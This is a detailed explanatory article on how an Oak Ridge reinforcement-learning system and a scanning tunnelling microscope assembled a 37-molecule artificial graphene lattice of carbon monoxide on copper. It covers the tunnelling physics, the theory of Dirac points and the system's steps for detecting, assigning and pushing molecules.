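# The Oak Ridge AI that built artificial graphene molecule by molecule

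## What Oak Ridge built, and how a microscope moves molecules

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and the honeycomb arrangement of its atoms gives its electrons their unusual behaviour. Artificial graphene copies that honeycomb on another material. To make it, an experimenter places atoms or molecules on a metal so that the electrons at its surface gather in a honeycomb pattern. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee, built a small piece of artificial graphene from 37 carbon monoxide (CO) molecules on a copper crystal. They moved the molecules one at a time with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which images and moves single atoms or molecules with a sharp metal tip held less than a nanometre from a surface. A machine-learning system chose the settings for the moves, and a human operator stepped in when the tip needed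 repair. The job took more than 25 hours, according to *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026), a news item on the French site Techno-Science. The team then measured the electrons in the finished pattern and found a dip near the energy of graphene's Dirac point, where two electron bands touch and few states are available.

The copper crystal is Cu(111), cut so that its surface atoms form a triangular grid with a spacing, a, of about 0.254 nm. Some of its electrons are confined to the surface, where they move almost freely in two dimensions. A CO molecule ties up these electrons at the spot where it stands. In the preprint on the work, *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) set the molecules in a triangular grid with neighbours 6a apart, about 1.5 nm. The gaps between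 the molecules, one in the middle of each triangle, form the honeycomb, and its pattern repeats at about six times the distance of real graphene's. A hexagonal patch with four molecules along each edge takes 37 molecules. At this spacing it would measure about 9 nm from corner to corner and contain 54 triangles standing in for carbon atoms.

### Dates and people

Members of the Oak Ridge group were making artificial graphene lattices by early 2024, before the lab announced this work on 2 September 2026 and the press, in Adrien's item of 21 September, treated it as new. *Topological States in Artificial Lattices of Graphene by STM*, a talk by Baddorf, Yang and colleagues to the American Physical Society in March 2024, reported assembling CO on Cu(111) into islands of modified honeycomb lattices and into narrow graphene-like wires. The group already used machine learning in that work, but only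 to help build junctions between wires of different widths.

Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues presented the learning system to the same society in March 2025. *Artificial structures using reinforcement learning based matter manipulation* described a program that finds the molecules in an image, assigns each to a target and learns how to push it there. These are the main parts of the later system, but the abstract doesn't mention graphene or a 37-molecule lattice. Both are in the preprint of 4 August 2025, which has images of the lattice at successive stages of construction and spectra from the finished structure. The lattice was therefore finished nearly thirteen months before the announcement, if not earlier.

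The journal version came out between those two dates, in volume 20 (2026) of the American Chemical Society's *ACS Nano*, starting on page 3393. Its figures bear a 2025 copyright, so it probably went online before the end of that year. The announcement most likely concerns the lattice of August 2025, rather than a second one built for the journal. The best evidence is a July 2026 review by some of the same researchers, *Self-Driving Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Narasimha, Bulanadi and colleagues, 2026). It cites the journal article under the preprint's title and with the same seven authors. It describes the work in the same order, with trial moves first, then training, then the construction of one artificial graphene lattice, and mentions no further run. The figure of 25 hours does not come from the preprint, which gives no total time for the build.

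By 2026 the group had also presented work on kagome lattices, which are patterns of triangles that share corners. *On-Surface Atom Manipulation for Simulating Quantum Many-Body States*, a conference talk by Yang, Narasimha and colleagues, covered these alongside graphene-like lattices and ways to tune how easily electrons hop from site to site.

The preprint's seven authors all work at Oak Ridge's Center for Nanophase Materials Sciences, a Department of Energy facility open to outside scientists. Ganesh Narasimha wrote the code for the training and the automated experiment, with input from Rama Vasudevan. Mykola Telychko prepared the experimental set-up, and he and Narasimha ran the manipulation and compiled the data. Wooin Yang made the spectroscopic measurements and helped to design the software that detects molecules. Arthur Baddorf, An-Ping Li and Vasudevan conceived and supervised the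 project, and Panchapakesan Ganesh contributed to the original idea. The department's Office of Basic Energy Sciences funded the experiments through a project called "Precision Atomic Assembly for Quantum Information Science", which had also paid for the 2024 talk. The centre supported the work on the algorithms. The learning system was thus developed within a group that already knew how to build these lattices and wanted to build them with less labour.

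### Tunnelling current, images and spectra

Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built the first STM at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1981. The instrument applies a voltage between its tip and a conducting surface, with a narrow gap of vacuum in between. In classical physics no current could cross at such low voltages. In quantum mechanics the wave that describes an electron does not end abruptly at the edge of the metal. It dies away over a short distance outside, and if the tip is near enough to reach into that tail, some electrons get across. Physicists call this tunnelling. At small voltages the current I follows, to a good approximation,

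I ∝ V · e^(−2κd), where κ = √(2mφ) / ħ.

Here V is the voltage, d the width of the gap, m the mass of the electron, ħ the reduced Planck constant, and φ the work function, which is the energy it takes to pull an electron out of the metal. For Cu(111), φ is about 4.9 electronvolts, which makes 2κ roughly 23 per nanometre. Widening the gap by 0.1 nm, less than half the distance between adjacent copper atoms, therefore cuts the current about tenfold.

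This steepness gives the STM its resolution. An atom 0.2 nm further up the tip carries only about a hundredth of the lowest atom's current, so in a good tip nearly all the current flows through the single atom at the end. The steepness also means that the microscope in effect becomes a different instrument if that last atom shifts or the tip picks up a molecule from the surface, a weakness that affects the whole Oak Ridge project.

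To make an image, the microscope sweeps the tip over the surface line by line while a feedback circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current constant. The recorded heights form the image, which depends as much on where electrons are available as on where the atoms are. For example, CO molecules stand up from a copper surface, but they appear as dark hollows when imaged with an ordinary metal tip because they reduce the supply of electrons around them.

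The same tip can measure how many electron states exist at each energy. The operator holds it over one spot, switches off the feedback so that the height stays fixed, and sweeps the voltage. At a voltage V, electrons within a window of energies eV wide can tunnel. Raising V slightly widens the window, and the extra current depends on how many states lie in the added range. The slope of current against voltage, dI/dV, therefore follows the density of states at that energy, just below the tip. Positive voltages on the sample probe its empty states, and negative voltages probe its filled states.

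In practice, experimenters measure the slope directly. The Oak Ridge team added a ripple of 10 millivolts at 743 cycles a second to the voltage. They measured how strongly the current responded with a lock-in amplifier, which picks out the part of a signal oscillating at a chosen frequency. The result is only a rough count of states, because the tip has its own electronic structure and tunnelling gets easier as the voltage rises. To remove these effects, the team divided each spectrum from the lattice by one from bare copper.

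### Moving a molecule sideways

An STM tip disturbs the surface very little at imaging distance. When the tip is closer, the forces between it and a molecule become strong enough to move the molecule, and an experimenter can use them to move it deliberately.

On Cu(111) a CO molecule stands upright on top of a copper atom. To move it, the microscope first brings the tip directly over the molecule. It then lowers the tip by changing the voltage and current settings, which together determine the tip's height. At a given voltage, the feedback circuit must bring the tip closer to obtain more current. A typical imaging setting might be 100 millivolts and 0.1 nanoamperes. For moving molecules, Narasimha and colleagues found from experience that 10 to 30 millivolts and 70 to 90 nanoamperes worked well. From the imaging setting to the middle of these ranges, the ratio of current to voltage rises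 by a factor of about 4,000. The ratio rises tenfold for every 0.1 nm the tip descends, so the tip must come down by a little over a third of a nanometre, which is most of the gap.

With the tip down, the microscope slides it sideways towards the target, at 0.5 to 5 nm a second in the Oak Ridge experiments. The molecule is most stable on top of a copper atom, and an energy barrier separates each such site from the next. As the tip moves off centre, its force on the molecule lowers the barrier on one side until the molecule jumps to the neighbouring atom, 0.254 nm away. The tip moves on and the molecule jumps again. At the end of the path the microscope returns to its imaging settings, the tip withdraws, and the molecule stays on the last site it reached. A new image shows whether that site was the right one. The move can fail because the molecule may slip away from the tip early, stick to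 another CO molecule, or not move at all.

In *The Force Needed to Move an Atom on a Surface*, Ternes and colleagues (2008) measured how hard the tip must push, using a microscope that records force and current together. Moving a CO molecule on Cu(111) took a sideways force of about 160 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton), while a cobalt atom on the same copper took only 17. The energy barrier can be estimated from the force. If the energy varies as a sine wave along the path between sites, the barrier height is the maximum force times the spacing divided by π, or about 0.08 electronvolts for CO.

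The Oak Ridge team worked at 9.7 kelvin, or 9.7 degrees above absolute zero, mainly because this barrier is so low. At that temperature the typical thermal energy is less than a thousandth of an electronvolt. The barrier is nearly a hundred times larger, so a molecule left alone will in effect never hop. At room temperature the barrier is only about three times the thermal energy. A molecule would hop tens of billions of times a second, if it stayed on the copper at all, and no pattern could last. The cold also sharpens the spectra. Heat spreads the energies of the tunnelling electrons over about 3 millielectronvolts at 9.7 kelvin but about 90 at room temperature, which is more than enough to hide the features that identify artificial graphene.

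The vacuum keeps other molecules away. At a pressure of a millionth of a millibar, a billionth of an atmosphere, stray gas can cover a clean surface in a few seconds. Ultra-high vacuum, at least a thousand times lower in pressure, extends this to an hour or more. Cold walls around the sample extend it much further because stray gas freezes onto them. A build that lasts more than a day needs both the vacuum and the cold walls. The team cleaned its copper crystal by repeatedly bombarding it with neon ions and heating it. It then let in a trace of CO, at a hundred-millionth of a millibar for ten seconds, with the copper at about 12 kelvin. That is less than a tenth of the dose for a full layer, so the molecules landed far enough apart for the tip to pick out one at a time.

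Little of this is new. Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, were the first to position single atoms with an STM, and in 1990 they published an image of the company's initials in 35 xenon atoms on nickel. Three years later Eigler, Michael Crommie and Christopher Lutz closed a ring of 48 iron atoms on Cu(111) and saw the surface electrons form standing waves inside it, showing that placed atoms could shape a metal's electrons. Gomes and colleagues (2012), in *Designer Dirac fermions and topological phases in molecular graphene*, used CO molecules on the same surface to make the first artificial graphene of this type. Yan and Liljeroth (2019) reviewed such work as a field in *Engineered electronic states in atomically precise artificial lattices and graphene nanoribbons*. More than a decade before the Oak Ridge announcement, NIST, the US standards institute,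 had a computer assemble cobalt atoms into simple shapes on copper without human intervention.

### Learning from rewards

Automation is difficult because settings that work with one tip do not carry over to the next. In *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning*, Chen, Aapro and colleagues (2022) note that experimenters do not know in advance which tip position, voltage and conductance will move an atom, and must find them again for every combination of atom, surface and tip end. Poor settings may leave the molecule where it was or change the end of the tip. If the tip changes, the operator has to stop and restore it, a slow process called tip conditioning. Skilled operators handle these problems by feel, and the Oak Ridge team wanted a program that could learn to do something similar from the results of its own moves.

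The method it chose, reinforcement learning, trains a program with numerical scores for what it does, so that nobody has to supply the correct answers. At each step the program, called the agent, receives a description of the situation, the state. It picks an action, the situation changes, and it receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it goes from states to actions is its policy, and training consists in adjusting the policy so that the rewards add up to more. For the Oak Ridge agent, a small neural network, the state is the molecule's position, its target and the direction of the move. The action is a choice of voltage, current and tip speed. The reward rises as the molecule ends up nearer its target, with a large bonus for arrival. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, so what the agent tries to increase is the sum

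r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

in which r₁ is the reward for the present move, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ a number below one. The team set γ to 0.8, and a reward three moves further on therefore has about half its full weight. The agent gives up some immediate gain if that puts the molecule in a better position for the moves that follow.

This concern with sequences is why the group preferred reinforcement learning to Bayesian optimisation, which it had already used to tune an STM's imaging settings in as few as 20 tries. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. In their 2026 review, Narasimha and colleagues call reinforcement learning "not myopic" by comparison, because an agent can learn a long series of actions even when rewards are rare. But it needs a lot of data. A program learning a video game can play many thousands of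 rounds in a day, whereas every move of a real molecule requires a slow scan of the surface and puts the tip at some risk. The Oak Ridge team therefore recorded trial moves first and trained the agent on them. Only then did they let it choose settings on the microscope, where it continued to learn as it built.

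## Theory: why a pattern of molecules makes copper's electrons act like graphene's

The Oak Ridge system learned how to push molecules, but the team gave it a pattern whose effect on electrons physicists already knew. Park and Louie (2008) calculated that a triangular grid of repulsive spots makes an ordinary sheet of electrons behave like graphene's. Their article, *Making Massless Dirac Fermions from a Patterned Two-Dimensional Electron Gas*, came out in *Nano Letters* in 2009, three years before Gomes and colleagues' hand-built lattice. The theory uses little more than waves and symmetry. It also predicts the energy of the Dirac point, which an experimenter can compare with a spectrum.

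### The electrons on the copper surface

The surface electrons of Cu(111) can move only along the surface, so physicists call them a two-dimensional electron gas. The regular spacing of the atomic layers below rules out a range of energies for electrons moving straight down. A surface electron with an energy in that range has no state inside the crystal to move into, and it has too little energy to escape into the vacuum.

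Each electron in the gas is a wave, and its energy depends on its wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength:

E = E₀ + ħ²k² / 2m*

Here E₀ is the bottom of the band, the lowest energy a surface electron can have. The effective mass m* replaces the electron's true mass to account for the influence of the crystal. Energies in this section are relative to the Fermi level, the energy up to which electrons fill the available states at low temperature. The Fermi level corresponds to zero volts in an STM spectrum.

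Both constants are well known for Cu(111), though the effective mass is less certain than E₀. Slot, Gardenier and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental realization and characterization of an electronic Lieb lattice*, put E₀ at −0.445 electronvolts (eV) and used an effective mass of about 0.40 electron masses. *Characterization of the Magnetism and Conformation of Single Porphyrin Molecules* (2022) gives 0.38 for the mass, and some measurements give 0.44. The estimates below use −0.445 eV and 0.38.

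With these values, electrons at the Fermi level have a wavelength of about 3 nm. A grid of obstacles affects them most when its spacing is of the same order. Von Oppen (2013) notes in *The beauty is in the decoration*, a commentary on the hand-built lattice, that such a spacing also brings the Dirac point close to the Fermi level. In two dimensions, the formula also gives the same number of states per unit of energy at every energy above E₀, so the bare surface state has no dip of its own.

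A CO molecule acts as an obstacle to this gas. *Density-functional investigation of molecular graphene*, a 2014 paper, calculated the electronic structure from the atoms, with no fitted obstacle, and found that the molecules push the surface electrons into the gaps while little charge passes between molecule and metal. Simpler models replace each molecule with a disk inside which an electron's potential energy is higher. Slot and colleagues used a disk 0.6 nm across and 0.9 eV high, while *Desiging Artificial Lieb Lattice on Metal Surface* (2016) used one 0.5 nm across and 7 eV high. Both were fitted to experiments. The second disk is almost eight times as high, but both heights exceed the kinetic energy of the relevant electrons, which is about 0.76 eV in the Oak Ridge lattice, so either disk keeps most of these electrons away from the molecule.

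### Molecules in triangles, electrons in a honeycomb

The molecules form a triangular grid, with the electrons arranged in a honeycomb. The laboratory's announcement incorrectly refers to a "perfect honeycomb pattern" of molecules.

Neighbouring molecules form triangles, half pointing up and half pointing down. Electrons gather at the centre of each triangle because that is as far as they can get from the molecules. Each triangle shares its three sides with triangles pointing the other way, so each centre has three nearest neighbours. Lines between neighbouring centres form hexagons, with one molecule in the middle of each. If neighbouring molecules are a distance d apart, neighbouring centres are d/√3 apart, which is 0.88 nm in the Oak Ridge lattice.

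The smallest repeating cell of the grid holds one molecule and two triangular gaps, one of each orientation, just as graphene's cell holds two carbon atoms. A finite patch has fewer than two gaps per molecule because the molecules on its edge have bare copper on one side. A full hexagon with n molecules along each edge contains 3n(n − 1) + 1 molecules and 6(n − 1)² gaps. For n = 4, these formulas give the Oak Ridge numbers of 37 molecules and 54 gaps.

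Ghaemi, Gopalakrishnan and Hughes (2012) observe in *Designer quantum spin Hall phase transition in molecular graphene* that a periodic array of repulsive molecules always imposes its "dual", the lattice formed by the gaps, on the electrons. The terms can be confusing because physicists call the same grid both "hexagonal" and "triangular". In SLAC's press release on the hand-built lattice, *Molecular Graphene Heralds New Era of 'Designer Electrons'* (2012), one caption describes a hexagonal pattern of CO acting on the electrons, and another describes the electrons forming a nearly perfect honeycomb. Both are correct, since the first refers to the arrangement of the molecules and the second to that of the electrons.

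If the CO molecules formed a honeycomb, the largest gaps between them would be the empty hexagons, whose centres form a triangular lattice with one site per cell. The lowest electron band would then be separate from the others, and there would be no Dirac point between the two lowest bands.

### Why two bands touch

Park and Louie start from free waves and add the obstacles as a disturbance. A periodic grid can change a wave's wavevector (an arrow of length k that points in the direction of travel) only by fixed steps, which the grid's spacing determines. The grid mixes waves whose wavevectors differ by such a step, so the wavevectors inside one hexagon, called the Brillouin zone, are enough to list all the possible states. The hexagon's centre is called Γ, its corners are the K points, and the middles of its edges are the M points. The distance from Γ is 4π/(3d) for K and 2π/(√3d) for M.

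Mixing matters most for waves of equal energy. At a corner there are three, with wavevectors of the same length pointing 120 degrees apart. The grid turns each of them into each of the others with the same strength, W, which is positive for a repulsive grid like this one. Suppose a state contains the three waves in amounts c₁, c₂ and c₃. The energy shift δ that the mixing produces must satisfy

W(c₂ + c₃) = δc₁, W(c₁ + c₃) = δc₂, W(c₁ + c₂) = δc₃.

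If the three amounts are equal, δ is 2W. If they add up to zero, then c₂ + c₃ equals −c₁, and likewise for the others, so δ is −W. Three amounts can add up to zero in two independent ways, so the three waves produce one state at 2W and two states at the same energy, −W.

The shapes of the states explain these shifts. In the state at 2W, the crests of all three waves coincide on the molecules, where the repulsion is strongest. In the pair at −W, the waves cancel at the centre of every molecule. The pair can be written so that one state peaks in the upward triangular gaps and the other in the downward ones. The two kinds of gap are equivalent, so the two states must have the same energy. The two lowest bands must therefore meet at K, and the point where they meet is the Dirac point.

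Away from K the bands separate. Park and Louie found that for a small change q in the wavevector, in any direction, the energy changes by

±ħvq, with v = 2πħ / 3m*d.

Plotted against the two components of q, the bands form a pair of cones that touch at their tips, as they do for massless particles, whose energy is proportional to momentum. The speed v is half that of a free surface electron with the same wavevector and does not depend on W. It is about 420 kilometres a second for the Oak Ridge spacing, compared with roughly 1,000 in real graphene. Electrons on the hand-built lattice moved about 900 times slower than light. SLAC's release describes them as travelling "as if they were moving at the speed of light", but this applies only to the form of the equation.

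The cones also produce the dip in the spectrum. States within a narrow range of energy lie in a thin ring around K. The ring's circumference is proportional to its distance in energy from the Dirac point, so a plot of the number of states against energy is a V that reaches zero at that point.

A second description starts from the gaps. It treats each one as an artificial atom and lets electrons hop between neighbours with a strength t. For a honeycomb this gives

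E = E_D ± t · |1 + e^(i**k**·**a₁**) + e^(i**k**·**a₂**)|,

where E_D is the Dirac energy, **k** is the wavevector, and **a₁** and **a₂** are the two steps that carry one cell onto its neighbours. At K the three terms point 120 degrees apart and cancel, leaving E_D. Yan and Liljeroth stress that this holds for any honeycomb, whatever its sites consist of. At M two of the terms cancel and one remains, so the energies are E_D + t and E_D − t.

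The M points lie close to the Dirac point in a spectrum, so they are easy to mistake for part of its signature. The bands level off at M, which packs many states into a small range of energy and produces a peak. A graphene-like spectrum therefore has a dip from K between two peaks from M. In *p Orbital Flat Band and Dirac Cone in the Electronic Honeycomb Lattice*, Gardenier, van den Broeke and colleagues (2020) interpreted their measurements on a different CO honeycomb this way and took the distance between the peaks as roughly 2t.

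### Estimating the energy of the Dirac point

The simplest estimate ignores the strength of the molecules and asks only what energy a free surface electron has at K:

E_K = E₀ + ħ²K² / 2m*, with K = 4π / 3d.

For d = 6a, or 1.524 nm, K is 2.75 per nanometre and the kinetic term is 0.76 eV, which puts the Dirac point about 0.31 eV above the Fermi level. Before building the large lattice, the Oak Ridge team had its system assemble a single cell with a spacing of 7a. For a full lattice with that spacing, the same formula puts the Dirac point 0.11 eV above the Fermi level.

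| Spacing between molecules | d (nm) | Estimated Dirac energy (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| 5a | 1.27 | +0.65 |
| 6a, the 37-molecule Oak Ridge lattice | 1.52 | +0.31 |
| 7a, the earlier Oak Ridge cell | 1.78 | +0.11 |
| 7.6a, the hand-built lattice of 2012 | 1.92 | +0.03 |
| 8a | 2.03 | −0.02 |

The energy falls quickly as the molecules move apart, because it is proportional to the square of K, and K is proportional to 1/d. Gardenier and colleagues give the useful range of the copper surface state as −0.45 to +0.5 volts. A spacing of 5a would put the lattice's Dirac point outside that range, so 6a is the smallest whole multiple of a that should work.

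Counting electrons leads to a similar conclusion. The bare surface state holds about 0.7 electrons per square nanometre, or 1.4 for each cell of a 6a lattice. Filling the lower band up to the Dirac point takes two electrons per cell. At this spacing there are too few, so the Dirac point must lie among the empty states, at positive voltage.

The estimate ignores the molecules' repulsion, which raises the Dirac energy. Ghaemi and colleagues subtract a term for the repulsion from the free value, but their simplified potential averages to zero over the surface, so it leaves out the general rise in energy that repulsive molecules cause. With the disk of Slot and colleagues, that average rise is 0.13 eV at a spacing of 6a. The subtracted term, W, is 0.10 eV by Park and Louie's formula, so the net shift is about +0.03 eV. The narrower, 7 eV disk gives a net shift of about +0.11 eV. Mixing with shorter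 waves, which this calculation omits, reduces both shifts but cannot make them negative, because a purely repulsive potential never lowers an electron's energy. In this model, the Dirac point of a large 6a lattice should lie between 0.31 and 0.42 eV.

Using an effective mass of 0.44 instead of 0.38 would lower the estimate from 0.31 to 0.21 eV, before any correction for the repulsion.

The repulsion must also be strong enough for a dip to appear at all. The bands touch at K however weak the repulsion is, but Park and Louie warn that if the potential is too weak, the density of states never falls linearly to zero. This is because the upper band can fall below the Dirac energy elsewhere in the Brillouin zone, adding states that fill in the V. At M the grid mixes two waves, raising one energy by W and lowering the other by W. For the upper one to stay above the Dirac point, 2W must be larger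 than a quarter of the kinetic energy at K. A 6a lattice therefore needs a W of at least 0.095 eV. The softer disk gives 0.097 eV, which is barely enough, and the harder one gives 0.57 eV. The kinetic energy grows as the molecules get closer together, so a tighter lattice needs stronger repulsion for a clean dip.

The formulas also ignore the size of the patch. They assume an infinite lattice, but the Oak Ridge hexagon is only about 8 nm across between opposite sides. If its edges were solid walls, neighbouring energy levels near the Dirac point would be about 0.1 eV apart and there would be no smooth V. But the edges are open, so electrons leak out into bare copper, which blurs the levels and fills in part of the dip. Sites at the rim have slightly lower energy because they have fewer molecules around them, so any shift from the small size is probably downward and smaller than the blurring.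 Electrons also escape from the surface state into the bulk of the crystal. Gardenier and colleagues allowed for this with a broadening of 0.04 eV, and the density of states they measured at their lattice's Dirac point was low but not zero.

The review *Designer quantum states of matter created atom-by-atom* (Khajetoorians, Wegner and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a CO lattice of five by five cells, size no longer had a significant effect on the energies of the features. The Oak Ridge patch has a similar number of cells, equivalent to 27. But the five-by-five lattice, built by Slot and colleagues, had larger cells and covered about three times the area, so the comparison only partly supports the idea that the Oak Ridge patch is large enough to avoid significant size effects on these energies.

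The dip that Narasimha and colleagues attribute to the Dirac point is near +0.08 eV, well below the estimate for their spacing and close to the estimate for a spacing of 7a. The molecules' repulsion would increase the disagreement, and a larger effective mass would remove only part of it.

### From proposal to hand-built lattice

Park and Louie made their proposal with semiconductors in mind. They calculated bands for electron gases with effective masses of 0.02 and 0.04 and for grids with spacings of 20 and 40 nm, which they thought laboratories could achieve or nearly achieve. In one example, the density of states was linear over only about 0.03 eV. *Engineering artificial graphene in a two-dimensional electron gas* (Vignale, 2009) credits them with the general idea and treats a potential with honeycomb symmetry. In a note added to their article, Park and Louie acknowledged a similar method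 that Wunsch, Guinea and Sols had developed independently for cold atoms held by light. Guinea later supplied the theory for the experiment on copper.

Hari Manoharan's group at Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory carried out that experiment, which Gomes and colleagues described in 2012. Copper let them use a grid about ten times finer than Park and Louie's, which made the energies correspondingly larger and easier to resolve. The lattices consisted of hundreds of CO molecules, and the group measured near the middle. *Artificial graphene as a tunable Dirac material*, a review by Polini, Guinea, Manoharan and colleagues (2013), gives the spacing of the basic lattice as 1.92 nm, the temperature as 4.2 kelvin and the hopping strength t as 0.090 eV. It describes this lattice as "quasi-neutral", meaning that its Dirac point lay close to the Fermi level. The simple formula puts the Dirac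 point at +0.03 eV, so theory and experiment agree well here.

The Stanford group then changed the spacing of the molecules. Larger cells hold more electrons, which moves the Dirac point down relative to the Fermi level, and smaller cells do the opposite. Moving the molecules thus had the same effect that engineers get in a semiconductor by adding impurities. By joining regions of different spacing, the group also made junctions between electron-rich and electron-poor areas that were as narrow as a single lattice spacing.

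Other changes tested whether the electrons followed the equation for massless particles, since a dip alone could have other causes. Extra CO molecules made the hopping alternate between two strengths, one twice the other. In theory, such a pattern, called a Kekulé distortion, should give the electrons mass and open a gap at the Dirac point. The gap appeared, and Polini and colleagues put the mass at 0.1 times an electron's. Guinea also calculated how to stretch the lattice along three directions so that the electrons would move as if in a magnetic field, though the experimenters applied none. The effective field reached 60 tesla. In a field, massless electrons should have an energy level exactly at the Dirac energy, and under this strain the level should occupy only one of the two sets of sites. According to von Oppen, the spectra had a peak at zero voltage on one set and a gap on the other.

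These results are much stronger evidence for graphene-like electrons than a single spectrum could be. They also mean that researchers already knew how the finished pattern would behave when the Oak Ridge team chose it as a target. The open question was whether a learning system could place the molecules accurately enough to reproduce it. Researchers still use the pattern as a starting point for new designs. *Topological property of graphene with triangular array of nanoholes* (2026) describes a plan for a graphene-like flake of 306 CO molecules and cites an experiment that used as many as 522.

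The calculations above ignore the repulsion between electrons. They work as well as they do partly because the copper beneath the surface screens that repulsion. Polini and colleagues estimate that the remaining repulsion between two electrons on the same site is only about half of t, so a theory that treats electrons one at a time suits this lattice. The weak repulsion also makes the lattice a poor place to study effects that depend on strong interactions.

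Park and Louie's theory predicts that the bands touch at K, but in first-principles calculations, Räsänen and co-workers found the CO lattice's Dirac cone at Γ, the centre of the Brillouin zone, along with a third, almost flat band. They attributed this to a mixture of honeycomb and kagome symmetry. Part of the difference could come from the choice of repeating cell, since a cell three times as large makes K and Γ coincide, but this would not explain the flat band. An STM spectrum cannot settle the matter, because it shows how many states there are at each energy but not their wavevectors. Photoemission can, because it uses light to eject electrons and measures both their energy and their direction. *Experimental observation of Dirac cones in artificial graphene lattices* (2020) applied it to a triangular layer of C₆₀, the football-shaped carbon molecule, on Cu(111) and found the cones at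 K, as Park and Louie's theory predicts.

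## How the system works: finding, assigning and pushing molecules

The lattice design sets the target positions for the 37 molecules. At the start, CO molecules lie scattered over the copper, and the Oak Ridge system has to move them to their targets. In each iteration, the program takes an image of the surface, finds the molecules in it, matches them to targets, pushes one molecule and takes another image to score the result.

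Two of these steps use machine learning. One neural network finds the molecules in the image, and another, the agent, chooses the voltage, current and tip speed for each push. For nearly everything else, the team wrote its own code or used standard libraries.

| Step | What carries it out | Where its rules come from |
|---|---|---|
| Find the molecules | YOLOv10s, an image-recognition network | Learned from about 100 labelled images |
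| Match molecules to targets | Standard assignment algorithm | Programmed |
| Choose voltage, current and speed | The agent, a small neural network | Learned from moves on the microscope |
| Choose the path | Straight line, with other routes for stuck molecules | Programmed |
| Score the move | Reward formula | Programmed |
| Correct for drift | Comparison with an anchor molecule | Programmed |
| Repair the tip | Human operator | The operator's experience |

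The program controls the microscope through Nanonis, the commercial software that an operator would normally use by hand. It sends Nanonis commands over a network connection as strings of bytes. The team based its control module on nanonisTCP, an open-source library that produces these strings.

### Finding the molecules

YOLOv10s is the small version of a general-purpose object detector from Tsinghua University. YOLO stands for "you only look once", because networks in this family process a whole image in a single pass. The network draws a rectangle around each object it detects and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program takes the centre of the rectangle as the molecule's position and uses the rectangle's size as a measure of the molecule's width.

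The team trained the detector on about 100 images in which people had marked the CO molecules, plus altered copies of those images. That is very little data for a network with about seven million adjustable weights, but the task is easy for image recognition. Every CO molecule looks much the same, and one image can show dozens of them. The team also tried an older version, YOLOv8s, which found single molecules reliably but was worse than YOLOv10s at telling apart molecules that had joined together.

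The program counts any detection with a confidence of at least 0.2 as a molecule. The team chose this low threshold to avoid missing molecules in poor images. A missed molecule can still block a path, and missing it can leave a target with no molecule assigned to it. However, the low threshold also makes the program more likely to mistake noise for a molecule.

The other setting deals with overlapping rectangles, which may be two detections of one molecule or one detection each of two neighbours. The usual test divides the area that two rectangles share by the total area they cover. If they are squares of width w, side by side with their centres a distance s apart, the result is

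overlap = (w − s) / (w + s).

The team set the limit at 0.5, which corresponds to a separation of w/3. With squares 1 nm wide, the test would keep two molecules as separate objects if they were more than 0.33 nm apart. Joined CO molecules on a copper row are about 0.51 nm apart, so the test would keep them separate. But YOLOv10 was designed to work without this filter, so the setting may have mattered more for YOLOv8s.

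### Matching molecules to targets

The detector lists positions but no identities, so the program has to decide which molecule goes to which target. It chooses the matching with the smallest total distance between molecules and targets. With 37 of each, there are about 10⁴³ possible matchings, far too many to try one by one, so the program finds the best one with a linear assignment algorithm from SciPy, a widely used library of scientific code.

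The best matching sometimes sends a molecule to a target other than its nearest. Suppose two targets are 3 nm apart. Molecule A lies between them, 1 nm from the left target and 2 nm from the right one. Molecule B lies 2 nm to the left of the left target. If A goes to the left target, B has to travel 5 nm to the right one, and the total is 6 nm. If A goes right and B goes left, each travels 2 nm and the total is 4 nm.

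Minimising the total distance also prevents straight paths from crossing, because swapping the targets of two crossing paths would make the total shorter. This helps avoid collisions, but a path can still run over a molecule that is waiting its turn or has already reached its target. The team's public code includes an optional penalty for such collisions, but the team found that distance alone was enough for simple structures. By contrast, the planner in *Efficient and Safe Molecular Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Solving* (2026) schedules the moves so that each molecule has an empty corridor when its turn comes.

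Assigning targets by distance alone caused a different problem when the team worked with more than about ten molecules. The program recalculated the assignments after every image, and they changed during a build. When two matchings have nearly the same total distance, a small shift in one molecule's position can change which is shorter, so a molecule halfway to its target could receive a new one. The team solved this by freezing the assignments after the first calculation. In later iterations, every molecule that is not being moved keeps its target, so the only target left for the moving molecule is its own.

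### Choosing the settings for a push

The agent receives the position of the molecule, the position of its target and the angle of the move, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The angle can be calculated from the two positions, but including it gives the network direct access to the direction of the move, which matters because molecules move more easily in some directions on a crystal than in others.

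The agent's output is three numbers between −1 and 1, which the program converts into physical settings:

- voltage, from 10 to 100 millivolts
- current, from 10 to 90 nanoamperes
- tip speed, from 0.5 to 5 nm a second

If the conversion is linear, an output of 0 sets the voltage to 55 millivolts and an output of −0.8 sets it to 19 millivolts. When the agent chooses a value outside these ranges, the program replaces it with the nearest permitted value, which keeps an untested choice from driving the tip into the copper.

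The voltage and current mainly control the height of the tip. The ratio of current to voltage changes by a factor of 90 between the gentlest permitted combination (100 millivolts and 10 nanoamperes) and the most forceful (10 millivolts and 90 nanoamperes). According to the tunnelling formula, this changes the height by about 0.2 nm, which is less than the spacing of the copper atoms. The agent must find a height within that range at which the tip grips the molecule without hitting it. The speed determines how long the push lasts, which is between one and ten seconds for a path of 5 nm.

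The network that makes these choices has five inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units each and three outputs. This comes to only about 68,000 weights, roughly a hundredth as many as in YOLOv10s. The network is a special-purpose controller, unrelated to the large language models behind chatbots, which have billions of weights and learn from text. It outputs only the three settings and cannot read an instruction, plan a lattice or explain a choice.

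### Scoring the result

After the push, the microscope takes a new image and the program measures how far the molecule now is from its target. The reward depends on how much nearer it has come. For a molecule that starts 5 nm from its target and ends d nanometres from it, the reward is

r = 2 × (5 − d), or r = 100 if d is within the tolerance.

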